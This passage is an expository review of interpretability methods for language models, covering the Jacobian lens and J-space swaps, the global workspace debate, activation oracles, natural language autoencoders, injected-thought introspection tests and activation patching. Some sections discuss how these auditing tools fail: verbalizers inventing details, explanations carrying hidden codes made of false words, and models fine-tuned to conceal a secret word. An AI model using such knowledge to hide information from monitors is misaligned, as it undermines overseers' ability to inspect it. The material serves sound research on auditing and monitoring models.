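A Jacobian from a single prompt is too specific. In a question about capitals, strengthening "Texas" makes "Austin" more likely, while in a question about space flight it might do the same for "Houston". Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency of a direction to make the model say a particular word, now or later. They therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the training data, and over all pairs of positions within each prompt:

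- J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

- J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves its input unchanged. Later positions matter because a model often retrieves a fact before using it. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. He points out that versions of the lens restricted to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens.

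Nanda also explains why measured slopes reveal intermediate steps that a fitted map hides. Suppose "Mars" has a strength of either 0 or 3 at some layer, and a later layer adds 1 to "red" whenever that strength exceeds 2. A line fitted to these cases has a slope of 1/3, so it reads "red" from an activation that contains only "Mars". The true slope, which the Jacobian measures, is zero at both 0 and 3, because making "Mars" slightly stronger doesn't change what the later layer adds. The Jacobian therefore doesn't show "red" until the model has computed it. Real networks respond more gradually, so the intermediate steps are less cleanly separated.

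Each token w now has its own direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score for a token with the normalisation included:

- score of w = (J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w) · h_ℓ / r(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, Γ holds the learned scaling factors of the final normalisation, and r is the size that the normalisation divides by. Because r is the same for every token, it doesn't affect the ranking.

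For the 64-layer model in the earlier table, a full set of these matrices would hold about 1.7 billion numbers, compared with 43 billion for a set of sparse autoencoders. Researchers calculate the matrices instead of training them. This takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the activation, so 25 prompts and 5,120 numbers require 128,000 passes over short texts, which can run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both older lenses.

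### The J-space and the swap

A ranked list doesn't tell us how much of an activation the listed words account for. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so J-lens vectors can rebuild almost anything if a researcher is free to use them all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, with no negative amounts:

- h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least 0 and k usually no more than 25

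The J-space is the set of all points that can be written exactly as a sum of this kind. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, which an algorithm called gradient pursuit finds approximately. The sum resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but the vocabulary fixes the dictionary in advance and each direction corresponds to a word. The sum is limited to 25 vectors because adding more improved the reconstruction no more than adding random directions did. In the layers where the lens gives sensible readings, the J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

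The same vectors make it possible to exchange one concept for another. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source word and the target word:

- c = V⁺h
- h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of the two vectors that best match h, and σ swaps those amounts. If h contains 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit removes 3.5 units of "spider" and adds 3.5 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both vectors doesn't change. The pseudoinverse is necessary because J-lens vectors overlap. If two vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.5, an activation made of only 4 units of the first has a dot product of 2 with the second, but the pseudoinverse correctly gives amounts of 4 and 0.

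### Reports and silent tasks

The first test asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this across fourteen categories, using replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers.

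The lens is built from effects on output words, so we would expect its vectors to influence those words. To test whether other directions that represent the same concept would work equally well, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance.

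| Direction used for the swap | Target among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The 5% fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the concept back into the J-space. The comparison favours the J-space part in one respect, because all the edits had the same length, whereas the J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The result shows which directions are most effective at a given strength, but comparing the two parts at their natural sizes would take another experiment.

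In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word being copied. Neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt or the output.

The same set-up gives weaker evidence that models control what enters the J-space. Mentioning a concept brought it into the readings almost as reliably as telling the model to concentrate on it, and forbidding the model to think about it made little difference. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it appear much less reliably, so models have some control beyond priming.

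The model did worse at two simultaneous tasks when one of them was a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think about citrus fruits and do the arithmetic during the same sentence, and the two rarely appeared at the same token. When one was present, the other was also present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. The computed answer appeared somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the arithmetic was the only task.

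### Swapping the middle of a chain of reasoning

Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires an unwritten step, as the Dallas prompt does. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, replacing the intermediate word with a random one from the same category made the expected new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

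The "spider" vector might already contain a trace of "8", so the swap might be changing the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers at different layers. If the intermediate swap worked only through a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

They also derived the intermediates without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues. The J-space part of these averages explained 10–15% of their variance, and swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28% of prompts, but in only 6% when they fixed the J-lens coordinates at their original values. Most of the remainder's influence therefore appears to pass back through the J-space in later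 layers.

A longer example, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", has two unwritten steps. The lens on Opus 4.5 first showed 21 at the top, then 42 about eight layers later, then 49 near the end.

If a J-lens vector stands for a concept in general, the same swap should work whatever the question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent to match. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 attempts for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or its directions for them differ from the J-lens vectors, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

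### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

On some tasks, a model uses information without passing it through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was equally visible in the lens readings for both tasks, so a word can appear there even when the model doesn't rely on it for the task.

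In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. On the two-step prompts, the heaviest version reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a given text. Performance on translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, which fits the idea that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise hold internally.

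Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but they can't predict which kind a new task will be. They suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic". The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true whatever the experiments found. Testing the claim requires a way to classify tasks in advance.

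### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can label only concepts whose names fit in a single token. It showed "black" in a test where the model considered blackmail, and "phot" for photosynthesis, so the reader has to guess the rest of the word. The list also doesn't show how its words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that spiders have eight legs or that the model is rejecting that answer.

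One extension is the template lens. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages for each of about 12,700 words, each ending just before the word would naturally appear, and averaged the activations at the end. If μ_w is the average for word w, μ the average over all words and Σ the covariance of the activations, the word's direction is:

- t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

The inverse discounts directions in which activations vary a lot, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. On 126 multi-step prompts, the J-lens became much worse as the unwritten word grew from one token to four, while the template lens performed about the same. Exchanging "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, because both are fitted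 to what the model is about to say. Someone also has to list the words beforehand. For unlisted phrases, the same paper trains two further models, which makes the method similar to those that produce whole sentences.

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain something that the averaged matrix fails to read across so many layers. They also report unintelligible readings at some positions in later layers, but have not measured how common these are.

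The largest omission is everything outside the J-space, which accounts for more than 90% of the variance in activations. Some of this is bookkeeping. When sparse autoencoder features were ranked by how strongly each pointed towards a few J-lens vectors, the lowest included one for Markdown headings and one for the first digit of a page range. But the remainder also contains facts about the text that a reader would want to know. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "Python" rose in the lens, while a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. A sentence that really was in the past tense strongly activated a tense probe, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A reading therefore shows what a model is ready to say, which can differ from what it has encoded about the text.

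### Repairs to the average

The J-lens counts every pair of positions equally, which several groups have identified as a source of noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the large slopes are concentrated in a small share of the pairs. Some of these pairs link a position to itself, and others involve a few positions that stand out across the whole text. The paper proposes building the lens only from the pairs with the largest slopes.

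The R-lens is meant to make early layers more readable by changing how the slopes are calculated. It uses layerwise relevance propagation, which replaces some of the exact slopes with fixed rules. The rules treat the scale in each normalisation step as a constant, treat each non-linear function as a straight line through the origin, and split the credit for a product equally between its two factors. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lenses and R-lenses for four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The two ordinary dense models use the standard rules. The other two, which send each token through only some of their parts, needed different versions, and for one of these the published lens is the one that performed best in a search over several variants.

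The J++ lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, combines several repairs. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out words that keep turning up for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace a J-lens. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present this as an early result, like one shared at a lab meeting. The learned weights also bring back some of the fitting that the J-lens avoided, so it would be worth checking whether the J++ lens ever skips ahead to the answer.

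### The workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several of the functions of such a workspace, and they take no position on whether language models experience anything.

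Some of the evidence is structural. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any point, and one or two within a single layer. A small group of attention heads was especially good at copying J-lens vectors between positions. When the researchers switched off those heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the most affected layers stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers.

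They also looked for ignition, the theory's term for a sudden commitment to one interpretation. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the proportions smoothly, but from about layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is useful evidence that something changes at this depth. It doesn't show that the change involves a workspace, since a network that has to settle on one reading of its input might behave the same way.

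The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has disputed the interpretation, and *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises his case. He argues that the older logit lens finds most of the same structure, so the Jacobian hardly justifies naming a new space. He also objects that the researchers set the boundaries between early, workspace and output layers after seeing the data, and reports that Anthropic's own code shows no clear three-part division in open models.

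The paper concedes much of this. It describes the logit lens as very useful and the late boundary as somewhat post hoc, and notes that some models have more gradual transitions. Its comparisons do favour the J-lens. The J-lens found known intermediate steps more often than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, though only modestly more often on two. Removing its vectors also disturbed the output about twice as much on multi-step prompts. These results rebut the charge that the Jacobian adds nothing, but they don't refute Hoel's point about the three-part division. If many models lack that division, it can't be a general feature of how language models work.

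Anthropic also invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, a group that includes the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory and several philosophers of mind. The paper already includes replies to some of their questions, because the team revised it partly in response to them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic paper's authors, during those revisions.

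The theory relies on signals looping back to earlier areas of the brain, but a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as there are layers, and that written tokens allow the process to continue. They accept that they have not found the separate specialised processors that the theory describes.

Suppressing the J-space while Claude models described their stream of consciousness made the descriptions detached and mechanical. It had the same effect on their descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The suppression seems to affect language about experience in general, so the result is no particular evidence that the models' accounts of themselves are true.

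### Replications on open models

Anyone can now try the method on Neuronpedia, which by July 2026 offered J-lenses for 12 models, including Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Welcome to the J-Space*).

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, did the most detailed replication, on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens made from 25 prompts. Swaps in tests like "think of a sport" had a weak positive effect. The lens was moderately successful at revealing silent tasks and the intermediate steps in translating and correcting typing errors. The layers fell into four or five overlapping bands, less tidy than the three in Anthropic's paper. The results on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes in their experiments or a weaker model.

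In the multi-step tests, swapping intermediate concepts at first seemed to work on Qwen, though weakly, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda suggests that "Paris" may be roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities. Given a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could work out "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them together. Swapping "France" would then change the answer even if the model hadn't reasoned step by step. He thinks this is unlikely in Anthropic's models, because the intermediate swap worked better than the answer swap in their middle layers, and follow-up experiments also counted against it. He suspects that the questions were too easy for Qwen. The causal evidence for step-by-step reasoning in the J-space therefore still comes mainly from Claude, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

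Other replications are mixed. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a clear difference between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also handles images. The difference was visible even when the lens was fitted on a single prompt, and fitting it on 100 prompts gave almost the same pattern as 1,000. This supports a change with depth, but not necessarily a division into three parts. The GPT-2 post reports a failed replication, but GPT-2 is a much older and smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have this kind of J-space.

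Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a shared working memory and that the J-lens gives an imperfect view of it. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. His group's most unusual finding depended on Qwen's vocabulary, which has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On puns, crossword clues and unexpected line breaks, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does this mean". An English-centred vocabulary has no single token for such a phrase, so the J-lens could not have shown it. Pushing the activations away from these phrases made the model more likely to miss the joke. For example, when given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value. Nanda calls the finding preliminary because removing the phrases' directions had little effect and a strong push can disrupt a model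 in other ways.

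## Reading the internal state as sentences

A sentence can show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" relate, which a lens's list of words can't. Several methods therefore use a language model to describe an activation in free text. This removes the limit of one token per concept, but language models write plausible sentences with or without evidence for them.

Patchscopes (2024) needs no training. A researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another run, whose prompt asks for a description of it. LatentQA (2024) trains one model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training data come from conversations in which the model being studied was told, for example, to talk like a pirate, and the correct answers are based on those instructions.

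### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended LatentQA to questions of any kind. The roughly one million training examples combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task can use any text, so it provides unlimited training data.

The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation v. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

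- h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling allows one oracle to read activations from different layers, and even differences between two activations.

In one test, the oracle read activations from 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never been trained on a fine-tuned model's activations, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

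*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes why activation oracles are still hard to use. They invent details, give vague answers, and sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Some also tend to answer "No". On a test for flattery, an oracle was right only half the time, although its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from cases without it fairly well. Better training questions reduced vagueness and invention, but the improved oracles still often invent details.

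Sampling several answers from the oracle helps identify which are likely to be correct. On the secret-word task, a single answer was correct 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but this left only about a fifth of the cases. Checking for agreement also can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

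### The round trip

Apart from predicting nearby text, oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer reads an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to rebuild h:

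- z = a text sampled from the verbalizer, given h
- ĥ = reconstructor(z)
- loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation h takes the place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, then applies a learned matrix and offset to its last activation. All activations are scaled to length one, so the explanation only has to convey a direction.

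The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. Its reward is essentially −‖h − ĥ‖². In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If three explanations have errors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, regardless of their content. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting behaviour.

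The verbalizer needs initial training because a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The verbalizer's first examples were therefore Claude's guesses, based on the text, about a model's processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

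They measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

- FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average activation h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The preparation alone typically gave scores of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to 0.6–0.8 for the NLAs in the paper.

The main tests covered Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with activations taken two thirds of the way through each model. A grader model used the explanations to answer questions with known answers, such as what kind of text the target was reading. Scores rose during training on all five sets of questions, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on classification. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but did best on four of the five sets. The target models differ too much for a strict comparison, but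 FVE is not a good way to rank NLAs for different models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether Opus 4.6 uses what the explanations describe. They returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", where the explanation at the line break mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the explanation to "mouse", "house" and "cheese", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, but the edit succeeded only about half the time.

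The edit might have promoted the word "mouse" directly, since the edited text contained it. In another experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more likely, although the edit contained no number.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

These edits show that some explanations contain information the model uses, but not that every text that rebuilds an activation describes it correctly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and that a wrong description can be enough.

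If the verbalizer wrote "violins" whenever an activation contained "Texas", the reconstructor would learn that "violins" stands for the Texas direction, because it trains on the verbalizer's own texts. The reconstruction would then be excellent despite the wrong word. Only the initial training and the penalty for departing from it discourage this.

True information can also earn no reward, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. With activations of length one, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a given text is:

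- lowest error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Here μ is the average of the activations that could have produced the text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, as all four directions do. The lowest possible error is 2 with or without the word, so minimizing the error doesn't favor writing it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well explanations that identify an activation also describe it correctly, using one released NLA with its own reconstructor as the judge. The explanation of an activation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With a sample size of only 35, the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the second result is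 hard to distinguish from guessing. The experiment also assumes that the original explanation was true. But the judge had an advantage over a human reader, who can't compare the text with the actual activation.

Explanations can also become less useful during training while reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. All the NLAs' test scores rose in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model might have solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written.

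### Invented details

An explanation from the Opus 4.6 NLA included the false claim that a passage about Korean history mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives another example, an explanation with the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the original text. Such errors are easy to catch by checking the text, but claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way.

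Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were more reliable about themes than about names or quotations. They also tried using the reconstructor to check whether claims were true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and seek other evidence before relying on an explanation.

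Lek and colleagues independently examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model classified between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. This measure is harsh, because it also counts a correct claim as unsupported if it describes something the open model had worked out but the text didn't imply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved.

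*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers a reason why training doesn't remove these claims. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in the explanations of a released Qwen NLA and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a clear difference. The test misses many claims that do matter, so the true share is probably higher. But separate probes also recovered the general topic from the activations much better than specific facts. If a name is missing from an activation, the verbalizer can only guess it, and a wrong guess barely worsens the reconstruction.

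Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during 50 extra training steps. This substantially improved accuracy but reduced detection of concepts that researchers had injected. Using the judge throughout training made the explanations vague instead. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task so that the explanation has to help remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation. This kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. Both remedies were evaluated on claims about the text, so they may not make claims about the model's reasoning more reliable.

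### Guessing from the text

A true explanation can still mislead if the verbalizer inferred it instead of reading it from the activation. Suppose the activation at "is" in the Dallas prompt contained only "Dallas" and "capital". The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer "Texas" from these, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the target model had made that inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could add inferences of this kind.

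Many tests can't show whether a description of activations adds anything to the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks used to evaluate these methods, the descriptions added nothing to what a model could learn from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model with the full text would probably do well on their five sets of questions too. Scores on those questions help track an NLA's progress, but they don't show that it reveals anything a reader of the prompt would miss.

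The secret-word task is more informative because the word appears nowhere in the text. Bazzani and Mossing devised another test, using facts that Qwen3-8B seems to register but can't report well, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text. This is good evidence that the activations held information the model couldn't readily state. The evidence comes from a group linked to Anthropic, so it isn't an independent check. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for these questions.

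Explanations were less useful for finding out why a model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and tested whether the explanation showed if the mark had caused the model's error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

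### Information hidden in the wording

An NLA could also pass information through word order or odd phrasing that means nothing to a human reader. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. In Denamganaï's test, having an unrelated model rewrite an explanation reduced reconstruction quality by 2.1% as much as replacing it with another activation's explanation.

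These checks would miss a code made of false statements, because paraphrasing preserves a statement's meaning. If "violins" were a code for Texas, its French translation would still lead the reconstructor to Texas. Dingeto found such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories, where the true contents were known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. An independently trained reconstructor depended on them much less but could still use the true claims. Swapping reconstructors is therefore a better test for such codes than paraphrasing.

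Dingeto attributes the released NLA's errors mainly to missing information rather than to a code. A result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leaves the question open for their NLAs. When they rewrote explanations to remove contradictions, reconstruction got substantially worse, which they expected because the rewrite removes information. But at least one of any two contradictory statements is false, so some false statements may have been helping the reconstructor.

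### Asking the model directly

A model might be able to report its own state without a trained verbalizer. Conversation alone can't settle this, because models are trained on many descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey tested it by placing a known concept in a model's activations and asking the model about it.

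Lindsey obtained a vector for each concept from "Tell me about" prompts, using the subtraction described earlier. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector while it was responding, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before naming the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own output.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests an underlying false-alarm rate below about 3%. The wording of the question mattered, since only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection when Lindsey just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual.

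Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply push a model towards saying "yes" by injecting them during unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Other researchers did find such a push in Mistral 22B, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). That paper traced how detection works in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B.

In Gemma, the injected vector activates a very large number of features in the next few layers. The researchers call these features "evidence carriers". Each responds to disturbances in certain directions, and together they suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise promote the answer "No". When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection, the model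 reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

The study also found that, for some pairs of concepts, adding the difference between their vectors triggered detection, and so did subtracting it. A single direction that makes the model say "yes" can't explain both results, although one direction did account for part of the effect.

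Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 42% of the time when there was none, and no more often when there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Assistant training may also suppress these reports. Removing the direction that drives refusals in Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The modified model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

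A denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, never gives a false alarm, and receives an injection in half the trials. If it answers "no", the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to 44%. The experiments also test whether a model can detect an artificial disturbance, which is a different task from reporting an ordinary intermediate step, such as "Texas".

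### Choosing between words and sentences

Sentences convey more than single words. During Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, an NLA described a suspicion that the user's first language was Russian, whereas the Jacobian lens might have shown only "Russian". An NLA also needs no question, so its output can include possibilities that nobody had thought to ask about, and can't be a guess based on the question.

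A lens gives less detail than a description in sentences, but it can fail in fewer ways. It applies the same fixed calculation to every activation and can't make up a quotation. Its readings can still be noisy or misleading, but a researcher can test them by swapping one word's direction for another's and seeing whether the model's answer changes. A sentence is harder to test because it contains several claims, and if editing some of them changes the model's behaviour, that doesn't confirm the rest.

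An NLA needs far more computation than a lens. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes roughly 16 trillion multiplications for a target the size of Qwen3-32B, compared with less than a billion for a lens reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. They consider it impractical to use an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

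Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and explained the average. This helped reveal fabricated answers, because signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the passage, but it obscured secret words, which were most visible at the start of the reply. It takes less compute to scan the text with a lens, generate several NLA explanations at the positions that look important, and edit any recurring claim to test it.

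## Tracing how labelled parts produce one word

A lens or a verbalizer may show "Texas" in the middle of the network, but a model can represent a word without using it. To find out whether "Texas" helped produce "Austin", a researcher has to trace the route between them. The usual methods do this for one output token at a time.

### Patching

A simple way to look for a route is to change one activation and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the Dallas prompt and the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The researcher records the activations on the Oakland prompt, then runs the Dallas prompt with one activation replaced by its Oakland counterpart. If the answer moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento", that activation carried information that differs between the two prompts.

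Researchers usually measure a patch's effect by how much it changes the difference between two words' scores. Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 4 on the Dallas prompt and trails it by 4 on the Oakland prompt. If a patch cuts the lead from 4 to 1, it has moved the difference 3/8 of the way from its Dallas value to its Oakland value. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, a ten-token prompt has 480 combinations of layer and position, and patching each one takes a separate run. Patching each neuron separately at each position would take about three million runs.

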